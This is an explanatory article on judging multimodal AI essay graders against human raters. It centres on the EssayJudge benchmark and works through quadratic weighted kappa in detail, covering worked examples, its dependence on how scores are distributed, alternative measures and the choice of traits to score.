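# Measuring agreement between multimodal AI essay graders and human raters with quadratic weighted kappa, trait by trait

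## Essay graders that read text and images

Automated essay scoring, the use of computers to score written work, dates to the 1960s. For nearly all of that time, its programs handled only text. Some newer ones can also process images. This matters when students are asked to describe a chart, map or diagram, because a program without the image can't tell whether the description is right.

In one exercise, a student sees a graph of Underground station passenger numbers in London and is asked to summarise the main features, make comparisons where relevant and write at least 150 words. A script then sends an AI model the graph, the question, the student's report and a description of what earns each score from 0 to 5 on one writing trait, such as grammatical accuracy. The model returns a single score, and the script repeats the request for each of the other traits, such as vocabulary and organisation.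 Human experts score the same report on the same traits. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *EssayJudge*, ran this procedure on 1,054 reports with 18 models and measured how closely each model's scores matched the human ones.

### Terms

The grader is an AI model that takes an essay and a rubric and returns a score. The rubric describes what earns each score, and a trait is one aspect of writing that gets its own score. For example, on the trait Su and colleagues call justifying persuasiveness, an essay earns a 5 if it covers and correctly analyses all the important information in the image. It earns a 3 if it covers some of that information with too little analysis, and a 0 if it leaves out the key information and makes no argument.

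*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) defines a grader as a mathematical function, and the definition carries over to essays with small changes:

$$f : (v, q, e, D_j) \mapsto \hat{s}_j \in \{0, 1, \dots, 5\}$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $e$ the essay, $D_j$ the rubric for trait $j$, and $\hat{s}_j$ the grader's score. Measuring agreement means comparing $\hat{s}_j$ with the human score $s_j$ over many essays, separately for each trait.

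In that exam study, however, the image shows the student's handwriting, which the grader has to decipher. In the Underground exercise, the grader receives the student's answer as text, and the image is part of the question. Both count as multimodal grading, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. In LLaVA-NeXT, one of the open models that Su and colleagues tested, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small adapter network then converts these into the same form as the numbers that represent words, so the model can process picture and text together. Most MLLM graders generate a score word by word, like any other text, and ordinary code extracts the number from the reply. Zhang, Su and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay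 Scoring with Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the score sensitive to things that have little to do with the essay, such as the design of the prompt.

Scoring can be holistic, with one overall score for the essay, or analytic, with a separate score for each trait. In their 2019 survey *Automated Essay Scoring*, Ke and Ng found that the vast majority of work had gone into holistic scoring. They said this was because essays with holistic scores were publicly available, and because it was commercially valuable to save human labour on the millions of essays written each year for tests like the SAT and the GRE. Holistic scores are much less useful for teaching, because a student who gets a low overall score learns almost nothing about which part of the essay to fix.

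The last term is the human reference, the human scores that the grader has to match. The reference is often the average of several raters' scores or a score they agreed on together. In EssayJudge, two experts scored every trait, and a team of three senior annotators resolved the larger disagreements.

### A short history

The first essay grader ran on punched cards. Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published on it from 1966. In 1967 Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, explained how it worked:

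1. At least four teachers judged the overall quality of each of 272 high-school essays.
2. Clerks typed the essays onto cards.
3. A program measured 30 surface features of each essay, among them its length in words, its commas, its spelling errors and the average length of its words.
4. A standard regression found the weights for these features that best predicted the teachers' judgments.

The predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.71. No feature on the list had much to do with what an essay meant, and Page acknowledged this. He called the qualities that a reader cares about "trins", for intrinsic, and the countable stand-ins "proxes", for approximations. For example, the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for aptness of word choice, which is a trin.

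Attempts to score traits automatically go back to at least 1966, when Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and tried to predict each rating with the same 30 features. Ke and Ng date the scoring of separate dimensions later, to 2004.

The project was then largely inactive for about two decades. According to Education Week (1995), the practical obstacle was that students in the 1960s typically wrote by hand and there were no personal computers, so someone had to type every essay before a machine could score it. Commercial essay graders arrived in the late 1990s.

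The field now uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) because of a 2012 contest, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored on the data science competition site Kaggle. Contestants had to predict the scores that human raters had given to thousands of essays on eight questions, all by American students in grades 7 to 10. The organisers ranked the entries by QWK, which measures agreement between two sets of ordered scores, corrects for chance, and penalises each error by the square of its size. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

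The best entry in the ASAP competition reached a QWK of about 0.80. It came from a British particle physicist, a data analyst at the US National Weather Service and a graduate student from Germany, according to EdSurge's *Score This* (2012). The ASAP essays became a standard test set for holistic scoring, and QWK became a standard metric for it.

A parallel trial tested nine commercial systems on some of the same essays, and its investigators reported that machines scored as reliably as people. Critics objected, among other things, that in four of the eight essay sets the human reference was the higher of two raters' scores whenever the raters differed, which favoured any system that rounded up. The dispute is an early example of how the choice of reference can change the result even when the grader stays the same.

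ASAP had holistic scores for all its questions but trait scores for only some. In 2018 Sandeep Mathias and Pushpak Bhattacharyya released ASAP++, which added trait scores for the remaining six questions, 10,696 essays in all. The traits were fairly coarse. Su and colleagues complain that a single "content" score has to cover coherence, persuasiveness and clarity of thesis.

Researchers began using general language models as graders in 2023, when Atsushi Mizumoto and Masaki Eguchi published an early trial. The strongest ASAP-era programs learned from up to 3,000 human-scored essays on the same question, whereas a language model can start from the rubric alone or with a handful of scored examples. Early results were mixed. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) recall in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* that models working from a prompt at first fell short of purpose-built systems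 on the standard essay sets.

All the essay scoring described so far used text alone. EssayJudge, released as a preprint in February 2025 and published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference that July, presents itself as the first benchmark for scoring essays with images.

### The essays in EssayJudge

The 1,054 essays in EssayJudge answer 125 questions. Zhang and colleagues identify them as answers to Writing Task 1 of IELTS, an international test of English. The EssayJudge paper doesn't name the test, but the wording of its questions fits. According to IELTS, candidates taking the academic version of Task 1 have about 20 minutes to describe a graph, table, chart or diagram in their own words and must write at least 150 words. The image contains all the information they need.

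Su and colleagues obtained the essays from an education company, along with teachers' overall grades. They kept the image, question, essay and grade, but dropped incomplete or low-quality responses, so the set may hold fewer very weak essays than a real test session would produce. Most of the writers were not native English speakers. The researchers expect their findings to hold for native speakers too, since nothing in the rubrics is specific to learners, but they did not test this.

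Two thirds of the essays (703) go with a single image, and the other 351 with several. Flow charts are the most common type of image, with 305 essays by Su and colleagues' count, followed by bar charts (211), tables (153), line charts (145), composite charts (107), pie charts (71) and maps (62).

More than a third of the essays describe a flow chart or a map, so the student mostly has to explain a process or a layout. The two most frequent questions, with 23 essays each, ask how an Australian town treats rainwater for drinking and how carbonated drinks are made. The question about the Underground graph has 16. The collection averages only about eight essays per question, far too few to train a separate grader for each question as ASAP allowed, so it suits graders that need little or no training.

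The image matters more for some scores than for others. Su and colleagues had the essays scored on ten traits, and only the rubrics for argument clarity and justifying persuasiveness mention the image. A grader could in principle judge spelling or punctuation from the essay alone, but would need the graph to notice that a student had reported a fall where it shows a rise. Argument clarity and justifying persuasiveness also fit the task somewhat awkwardly, because IELTS Writing Task 1 asks for a description, while Task 2 asks candidates to argue a point. It isn't obvious what would make a description of a drinks factory persuasive, other than being complete and accurate.

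The EssayJudge scores also differ from official IELTS marks, which examiners base on four criteria: task achievement, coherence and cohesion, lexical resource, and grammatical range and accuracy. Agreement with the EssayJudge scores is therefore not direct evidence of agreement with an IELTS examiner.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CUP&A Public Research Dataset Releases* also include PictureStories, a set of learners' essays that each tell the story shown in a series of images. The accompanying research focuses on predicting task adherence rather than a full set of traits. Most of the published evidence for trait-by-trait comparison with images comes from EssayJudge.

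### Why the test is agreement with people

An essay score, such as a 4 for organisation, records how a trained reader judges the essay against the rubric. It can't be checked like the answer to a maths problem, so the natural test of a machine's score is whether trained readers would have given the same one. This test is easy to run because many essays already have human scores, and it gives a single figure for comparing very different programs.

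High agreement with human raters does not show how a grader reached its scores. Page's program of the 1960s largely ignored word order and still predicted teachers' ratings fairly well. Page distinguished simulating human ratings, which is what agreement measures, from "master analysis", his term for accurately analyzing the essay itself, and he claimed success only at simulation.

The other difficulty is that human raters disagree with each other. Page published a table of correlations among five judges of the same 138 essays, four teachers and a computer, under the title "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he considered the judges indistinguishable. Almost three decades later, Education Week reported his estimate that two judges' essay scores typically correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60. The disagreement also varies by trait. In the 1966 ratings,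 the pooled scores of eight teachers had a reliability of 0.85 for mechanics but 0.72 for creativity.

Fox and colleagues report more recent figures. They work for Medly AI, a company that offers mock exams for the GCSE, the British school exams taken at 16. Two examiners independently marked each answer, and their QWK with each other was 0.84 in maths and 0.65 in English. The English test had only eight questions, and all the answers were typed, so it is evidence about grading from text. The best model in English, GPT-5.5, had an average QWK of 0.75 with the two examiners, higher than their QWK with each other.

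A plausible explanation for that result is that each examiner has habits and lapses that the other doesn't share, and both sets of errors lower the agreement between them. A grader whose scores fall near the midpoint of theirs can be closer to each examiner than they are to each other. A QWK therefore means little without the human figure for the same task. A QWK of 0.65 would match a second examiner on these English essays but fall well short of one in maths.

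## Calculating quadratic weighted kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for unordered categories, such as medical diagnoses. In 1968 he added weights, so that some disagreements could count more than others. The calculation uses only two columns of scores, the human reference and the grader's, so it is the same whether or not the grader received an image. For the same reason, research on how QWK behaves, which comes from text-only grading and simulated scores, also applies to essays about charts and pictures.

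### The formula

The calculation uses three tables, or matrices. Each has a row for every possible human score and a column for every possible grader score, so a 0 to 5 scale gives six rows and six columns.

- The observed matrix, $O$, counts essays. The cell $O_{ik}$ holds the number of essays with a human score of $i$ and a grader score of $k$.
- The expected matrix, $E$, holds the counts that chance would produce if the grader gave out each score as often as it really did, but without regard to which essay received it. To find $E_{ik}$, multiply the number of essays with human score $i$ by the number with grader score $k$, and divide by the total number of essays.
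- The weight matrix, $W$, holds the penalty for each combination of scores. On a 0 to 5 scale it is $w_{ik} = (i-k)^2/25$, where 25 is the square of the largest possible error. A one-point error costs 0.04, a two-point error 0.16 and a five-point error 1.

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,O_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,E_{ik}}$$

The numerator is the grader's total penalty, and the denominator is the total penalty expected by chance, so a perfect match gives a kappa of 1 and chance-level scoring gives 0. A grader that does worse than chance, for instance by giving its highest scores to the weakest essays, gets a negative kappa.

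### A worked example

Suppose the human scores for ten essays are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the grader always scores one point lower, giving 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. This is an extreme case of severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than the reference. The table shows the observed count in each cell, with the expected count in brackets. It leaves out the row for a human score of 0 and the column for a grader score of 5 because both are empty.

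| Human score | Grader 0 | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1) | 0 (0.2) | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.2) | 0 (0.1) |
| 2 | 0 (0.2) | 2 (0.4) | 0 (0.8) | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.2) |
| 3 | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.8) | 4 (1.6) | 0 (0.8) | 0 (0.4) |
| 4 | 0 (0.2) | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.8) | 2 (0.4) | 0 (0.2) |
| 5 | 0 (0.1) | 0 (0.2) | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.2) | 1 (0.1) |

1. Every essay has a one-point error, so the observed penalty is 10 × 0.04 = 0.40.
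2. Multiplying each expected count by its weight and adding the results gives an expected penalty of 1.36.
3. QWK is 1 − 0.40/1.36, or 0.71.

The grader's squared error is therefore 29% of what chance would produce. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) roughly describes QWK as the probability above chance that two raters agree. This is misleading, because the grader in the example never gave the same score as the human reference and still has a QWK of 0.71.

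### An equivalent form

The tables make it hard to see what determines kappa. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) gives a short derivation of a formula that needs no tables.

Each essay adds its own squared error to the top of the fraction, so the observed penalty is the sum of $(h-g)^2$ over all essays, divided by 25, where $h$ is the human score and $g$ the grader's. The expected matrix is equivalent to pairing every human score with every grader score, regardless of essay. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the average squared difference across all those pairs, multiplied by the number of essays and again divided by 25. The 25s cancel, and so does the number of essays, which leaves:

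$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference when each essay keeps its own pair of scores}}{\text{average squared difference over all possible pairs}}$$

Both averages break down into familiar statistics. The variance of a set of scores, $s^2$, is the average squared distance from its mean, $m$. The covariance, $\text{cov}(h,g)$, is the average product of the two scores' distances from their means, and it is high when essays with high human scores also get high grader scores. Over all possible pairs, the average squared difference is $s_h^2 + s_g^2 + (m_h - m_g)^2$. When each essay keeps its own scores, it is the same sum minus $2\,\text{cov}(h,g)$. Substituting both gives:

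$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(h,g)}{s_h^2 + s_g^2 + (m_h - m_g)^2}$$

For the ten essays, both variances are 1.2, the covariance is 1.2, and the means are 3 and 2. QWK is therefore 2.4 / (1.2 + 1.2 + 1), or 0.71, as before. The variances and covariance have to be averages over all $n$ essays. Many spreadsheet functions divide by $n-1$ instead, which would give 0.73 here.

Because the 25 cancels, QWK depends on the scores the raters gave, and the length of the rubric's scale has no effect by itself. The same two columns of scores give the same QWK on a 0 to 5 rubric and a 0 to 10 rubric.

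### What lowers QWK

Under the formula, QWK can fall because the two sets of scores are weakly correlated, have unequal spread, or have different means.

If the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores, QWK equals the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Otherwise, a positive correlation is higher than QWK.

QWK drops when the grader's scores are more or less spread out than the human scores, even if the grader puts the essays in the right order. The usual problem is compression, where the grader uses too little of the scale, so weak essays score too high and strong ones too low. Suppose a grader gives each of the ten essays a score halfway between the human score and 3, so a 1 becomes a 2 and a 5 becomes a 4. Its scores still have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, but their variance is 0.3 instead of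 1.2, and the covariance is 0.6. QWK is therefore (2 × 0.6) / (1.2 + 0.3), or 0.80.

The denominator includes the square of the gap between the mean scores, so kappa falls quickly as the gap widens. Scoring each of the ten essays one point low gives a kappa of 0.71, and scoring them two points low would give 0.38.

The same gap lowers QWK more when the human scores vary less. Suppose ten other essays have one human score of 2, eight 3s and one 4, and the grader is again always one point low. Both sets of scores now have a variance of only 0.2, so QWK is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 1), or 0.29. That is less than half of what it was, even though every error is the same size. This matters for trait scoring, because human raters often use only two or three points of the scale on some traits.

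Under this formula, a grader can't earn a good QWK by giving every essay the same middle score. Suppose it gives each of the original ten essays a 3, regardless of quality. Eight of the ten scores are within one point of the human score, but identical scores have no covariance with the human scores, so QWK is exactly 0.

### Other measures of agreement

The table compares QWK with the other common measures on these three examples. "Spread-out scores" are the original ten, and "bunched scores" are the set with eight 3s.

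| Measure | One point low, spread-out scores | One point low, bunched scores | Always 3, spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | undefined |

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical. It is easy to explain to a teacher, but it treats an error of one point the same as an error of five. It also rewards a grader for guessing the most common score. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Kumar, Mathias and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for using QWK, since a program that always assigns the most common score can reach an accuracy of 60% or more on essay data but has a kappa of 0. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated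 Feedback Systems* (2025) also treats exact agreement as the less reliable statistic, because uneven score distributions can skew it.

Adjacent agreement is the share of essays on which the scores differ by at most one point. It allows for the small differences that are normal between human raters, but it is too lenient on a six-point scale. In the table it is 80% for the grader that ignored the essays and 100% for the severe one. It is more useful alongside QWK than as a replacement. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) reports both for text-only grading of literature reviews on nine criteria, because the human and model scores there cluster tightly around their averages, which can make QWK misleading.

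Unweighted kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. It treats near misses and large errors alike, so a grader that is always one point low scores worse than chance.

Linearly weighted kappa makes the penalty proportional to the size of the error, so a two-point error is penalized twice as heavily as a one-point error, compared with four times as heavily under QWK. Warrens (2011) shows in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* that this statistic is a weighted average of ordinary kappas, one for each point where the scale can be split in two. For example, one of them measures agreement on whether a score is "below 3" or "3 or above". In Warrens's example, two pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five ordered categories, and the kappas at the four splits were 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66, which combine to 0.65. The separate values show where on the scale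 agreement is weaker, which a single figure can't.

The choice between linear and quadratic weights can change how strong the agreement looks. Van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, reports an earlier comparison in which quadratic weights gave the higher value for 19 of 20 published tables of ratings. Quadratic weights always give the higher value when the two raters are never more than one step apart. On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement keeps 75% of full credit under linear weights and 94% under quadratic ones. Van Oest warns that researchers can choose lenient weights to make agreement look better. He also gives exam regrading as an example where less lenient weights than quadratic would suit, since large differences there quickly become unacceptable. Essay scoring still mostly uses quadratic weights, which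 makes published figures easier to compare.

Pearson correlation doesn't change if the grader adds a constant to all its scores or multiplies them by a positive constant. It is therefore a good measure of whether the grader puts essays in the right order, but not of whether the scores are right. *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* (Yannakoudakis and Cummins, 2015) makes this argument. A student who deserved a 3 and got a 2 has the wrong score even if everyone else also lost a point. The correlation is still worth reporting next to QWK, because a large difference between the two means that the average or spread of the grader's scores differs from the human raters'.

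### The dependence on the distribution of scores

The most persistent criticism of QWK is that it depends on how the human scores are distributed as well as on how good the grader is. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give a pass/fail example with 100 essays, in which the grader agrees with the human decision on 80. Kappa is 0.60 if the human passes 50 of the essays, but 0.49 if the human passes 80. (With only two possible scores, the weights make no difference.) They then simulated 5,000 human scores on a five-point scale and gave a simulated grader an error of two points on a quarter of the essays. As they varied the spread of the human scores, QWK changed substantially, although the average error stayed the same.

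Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric for Automated Essay Scoring*, show how much QWK depends on the distribution of scores. In one example, two raters score 1,000 essays and give a 9 to nearly all of them. They agree on all but four essays, or 99.6%, but their QWK is about 0.49. In another, the researchers took a program's results on an ASAP question scored from 0 to 3, where its QWK was 0.77. Without changing the number of exact agreements, they moved more of them onto the score of 1, and QWK fell to 0.60. They then swapped two numbers on the diagonal of the table of human and program scores, so that most of the agreements fell at an end of the scale instead of near the middle, and QWK rose to 0.86.

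The equivalent form explains all of these results. QWK measures error relative to how much the scores vary. Agreements at the end of the scale, far from the other essays, increase the variance, and agreements in the middle reduce it.

Whether this is a defect depends on what QWK is used for. If the purpose is to tell essays apart, a one-point error is worse when nearly all the essays deserve the same score, because the error is as large as the differences the grader is supposed to detect. The average error is a better measure of how wrong a student's score is likely to be, since the spread of the other students' scores is irrelevant to that. I think the criticism is strongest when QWK values are compared, including across traits. QWKs of 0.45 on punctuation and 0.60 on organisation may differ only because the human raters used a narrower range of scores for punctuation.

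A second criticism is that kappa can be lower for a grader whose overall mix of scores is closer to the human mix. Yannakoudakis and Cummins compare two graders on 100 essays, of which 80 deserve to pass. One agrees with the human decision on 40 essays and has a kappa of 0.12. The other agrees on 65, passes about as many essays as the humans do, and has a kappa of 0. They call this a paradox, but the kappa of 0 is justified. The second grader passes 75% of the essays that deserve to pass and 75% of those that deserve to fail, so its decisions carry no information about quality.

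They have a stronger point about errors of equal size. Suppose a grader scores five of the ten spread-out essays one point too high and the other five one point too low, giving 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4. Every error is one point, as it was for the severe grader. But QWK is 0.62 for this erratic grader and 0.71 for the severe one, because the gap between the severe grader's mean and the human mean raises the penalty expected by chance. Someone who plans to correct the grader may welcome that difference, since severity can be fixed by adding a point to every score and erratic scoring has no such simple fix. The difference is harder to justify for someone who plans to use the scores as they are.

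QWK can also be higher for scores that are further from the human ones. A program that minimises its squared error makes predictions bunched around the average score. Vaughn and Justice proved that, for a linear model, the predictions with the highest QWK are those same predictions stretched away from the average. If the predictions correlate with the human scores at 0.70, stretching raises QWK from 0.66 to 0.70 but increases the average squared error by about 18%.

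### Proposed replacements

Yannakoudakis and Cummins advise against using kappa at all and prefer Kilem Gwet's AC coefficient with quadratic weights. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) test QWK with different numbers of essays, uneven score distributions and different score ranges. They similarly favour variants of AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scores.

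AC differs from kappa in its estimate of chance agreement. For unweighted scores the estimate is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $q$ is the number of possible scores and $\pi_k$ is the share of essays with score $k$, averaged over the human reference and the grader. This estimate shrinks when the scores pile up on one value, whereas kappa's estimate grows. In the pass/fail example with 80 agreements, AC therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.67 where kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

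That stability has a serious drawback. On the ten spread-out essays, with quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.86 for the grader that ranks the essays perfectly but is always one point low, and 0.91 for the grader that ignores the essays and gives every one a 3. In a footnote, Yannakoudakis and Cummins themselves say that a measure ought to penalise a system that always gives the most common score.

*Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) defends QWK as less sensitive to skewed distributions than simpler measures. This is true in the sense that a grader can't exploit a skewed distribution by repeating the most common score, but QWK can still change when the distribution changes. No single coefficient is enough, so a sensible report gives QWK with the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores, the exact and adjacent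 agreement, and the observed matrix. Doewes and colleagues also urge researchers to inspect the matrix before accepting a grader.

All the weighted measures also assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Vaughn and Justice point out that the difference between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5. The usual weights count both as one point.

### Half points and rounding

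When two raters give an essay 3 and 4, their average is 3.5, which has no row in a matrix of whole scores. Rounding the average can distort kappa. Suppose two essays have human averages of 2.5 and 3.5, and the grader gives each a 3. Both errors are half a point, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. Rounding the averages up to 3 and 4 removes one error, increases the other to a full point, and doubles the total to 1.

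The equivalent form accepts any numbers, so it can use the half points directly. Alternatively, adding the two raters' scores and doubling the AI grader's gives the same QWK as the unrounded averages, because multiplying both sets of scores by two leaves the ratio unchanged.

Doewes and colleagues tested how QWK changes when the same human ratings are combined in different ways. They trained three kinds of program on six ASAP questions, using as the target the higher of the two raters' scores, their mean, or their sum. The sum gave the highest QWK for every program on every question. On the first question, one program scored 0.66 against the mean and 0.74 against the sum, where 0.70 is a common minimum for practical use. They attribute the difference to the sum's longer scale, but doubling every score does not change QWK. The more likely explanation is that rounding the mean to a whole score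 lost information that the sum kept.

For the best program on that question, using the sum instead of the mean raised QWK from 0.71 to 0.78, while linearly weighted kappa went from 0.61 to 0.60.

Some software functions can introduce a different error because they build the matrices only from scores that occur in the data and then number them in order. If no essay has a 3, then 2 and 4 are treated as adjacent scores, and the penalty for confusing them drops to a quarter of what it should be. Supplying the full list of possible scores prevents this.

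### Confidence intervals

A QWK calculated from a sample of essays would have come out somewhat differently with other essays. The usual way to estimate by how much is the bootstrap:

1. Draw essays at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Calculate QWK for the new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

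The standard formula for a correlation's confidence interval roughly approximates the width of the interval for QWK, because QWK equals the correlation when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread. For a true value near 0.60, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 essays, and from about 0.56 to 0.64 with the 1,054 essays of EssayJudge. A difference of 0.05 between two graders on 100 essays is therefore weak evidence by itself that one is better. It is fairer to calculate both graders' QWK on each redrawn set of essays and find the range of the differences, since both graders score the same easy and hard essays.

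Essays that answer the same question are not independent. If a grader misreads one chart, it may misjudge every essay about that chart. Resampling whole questions, with all their essays, is therefore safer and usually gives a wider confidence interval.

### Combining topics and traits

Kumar and colleagues note that the ASAP questions have different scales, from 0 to 3 on some to 0 to 60 on another. Pooling all the essays in one calculation would make almost any grader look excellent, because most of the variance would come from differences between questions. The problem remains when every question uses the same scale. Suppose the essays on one topic average 2, those on another average 4, and the variance within each topic is 0.5. A grader that gave every essay its topic's average would have a pooled QWK of 0.80 without distinguishing between any two essays on the same topic.

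The usual remedy is to calculate QWK separately for each topic and then average the results, as Kumar and colleagues do. Their best system averaged 0.76 over the eight questions, ranging from 0.69 to 0.83. EssayJudge has only about eight essays per question, too few for a stable QWK on each, so pooling is hard to avoid. Subtracting each question's average score from both sets of scores before calculating the correlation gives a rough check on how much the topics contribute.

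Two questions can have the same QWK but very different rates of exact agreement. According to figures in *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, the human raters of ASAP had a QWK of 0.721 with each other on both the first and the seventh question. They gave identical scores to 65% of the essays on the first question but only 29% on the seventh, which has a longer scale.

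Averaging QWK over traits hides even more. If a grader is one point too severe on two traits, and the human scores are spread out on one and bunched on the other, as in the examples above, its QWK is 0.71 on the first and 0.29 on the second. The average, 0.50, describes neither trait. Averaging one trait over different topics can also mislead. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Holistic Scores* that "content" or "organisation" can mean different things under different rubrics, so they limit their study to one ASAP question. They also merge its six score levels into three, which makes their QWK values hard to compare with results on the full scale.

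### Verbal labels

Researchers often translate kappa values into words, using bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Less than chance |
| 0.01–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

The Landis and Koch bands are conventions, not based on evidence about how much agreement is good enough for any purpose. The same labels apply whatever weights are used, so the grader that is always one point low on the spread-out essays has "substantial" agreement by QWK, "fair" agreement by linearly weighted kappa and "less than chance" agreement by unweighted kappa. The labels also don't account for the task or for errors in the human reference, which limit how high a grader can score. A QWK of 0.65 is "substantial" in both GCSE English and GCSE maths,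 but it matches a second examiner's agreement only in English.

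## Choosing the traits and asking for a score on each

Before calculating QWK for a trait, evaluators have to decide which traits to score and how to ask the grader about them. Both decisions can change the result.

### Reasons to measure each trait

An average over traits can hide poor agreement on one of them. GPT-4o's ten trait QWKs in EssayJudge average 0.735, but they include 0.89 for lexical accuracy and 0.30 for argument clarity.

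Writing teachers distinguish lower-order traits, such as grammar and punctuation, from higher-order traits, such as content, argument and organisation. A rater can point to a misspelled word but has to weigh the whole essay to judge its organisation. Lower-order traits aren't always easier for an AI grader to score, though. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had a QWK of 0.57 on cohesion and only 0.20 on grammar for the same text-only essays by English learners.

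Trait scores are useful only if a student learns more from them than from the overall score. In the ASAP essays, Kumar and colleagues found that every trait score correlated above 0.7 with the overall score. At 0.7, the overall score accounts for about half the variation in a trait score. Separate scores can add information only from the other half, some of which is rater error. A grader could therefore give each essay one good overall score, repeat it for every trait, and still correlate fairly well with the human trait scores. Researchers call this halo, and it can occur even when the QWK on every trait is respectable.

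### EssayJudge's ten traits

Su and colleagues chose their traits in discussion with English teachers and linguists, and grouped them into word, sentence and discourse levels.

| Level | Trait | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Lexical accuracy | Precise words, correct spelling, minimal errors |
| Word | Lexical diversity | A wide range of words, without repetition |
| Sentence | Grammatical accuracy | No errors in simple or complex sentences |
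| Sentence | Grammatical diversity | Varied sentence structures |
| Sentence | Punctuation accuracy | No errors |
| Sentence | Coherence | Natural transitions between sentences |
| Discourse | Organisational structure | Clear paragraphs, each on a single theme |
| Discourse | Argument clarity | A clear central argument and a first paragraph that outlines the topic |
| Discourse | Justifying persuasiveness | Accurate analysis of all the important information in the image |
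| Discourse | Essay length | At least 150 words, with substantial content |

The rubrics require different kinds of judgment. For grammatical accuracy, an essay earns a 4 if it has "occasional minor errors that do not affect understanding" and a 2 if it has "numerous grammatical errors" and is hard to follow. The rater has to consider both the number of errors and how much they matter, which can lead to different scores. A learner who leaves out "the" in every sentence makes numerous errors that rarely confuse anyone, and the rubric doesn't specify whether that deserves a 4 or a 2.

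Raters score lexical diversity by judging how varied the vocabulary is, not by finding errors. An essay earns a 5 if its vocabulary is "rich and diverse", a 3 if the diversity is "average", and a 2 if the vocabulary is "fairly limited". The rater needs a sense of what is average, but the rubric doesn't specify whether to compare the essay with the writing of other English learners or of all writers. A teacher of learners and a model trained on huge amounts of fluent text may use different averages.

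Some of the rubrics overlap. The lower levels of the grammatical diversity rubric mention errors in complex sentences, so a student with poor grammar can lose marks on both grammar traits. This brings the human scores for the two traits closer together, regardless of how the AI grader scores them.

### Coarser and finer lists

ASAP++ has a different list of traits for each type of essay. All of its essays are text-only.

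| Type of essay | Questions | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 1 and 2 | Content, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions |
| Based on a reading passage | 3 to 6 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity |
| Narrative | 7 | Content, organisation, style, conventions |
| Narrative | 8 | Content, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions |

The 2026 study of argumentative essays by Favero and colleagues uses the five traits of question 1, in which students argue about the effects of computers on people. A single trait can cover several skills. "Ideas and content" covers how fully an essay develops its ideas, how clearly it expresses them and how well it supports them, which EssayJudge splits between argument clarity and justifying persuasiveness. "Conventions" includes punctuation, spelling, capitalisation, grammar and usage, most of which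 EssayJudge divides among punctuation accuracy, lexical accuracy and grammatical accuracy.

A student with a 2 for conventions doesn't know whether to work on commas or verbs. Finer traits fix that, but they require more human scoring. With two experts each scoring ten traits, the 1,054 EssayJudge essays needed 21,080 human scores before any discussion of disagreements.

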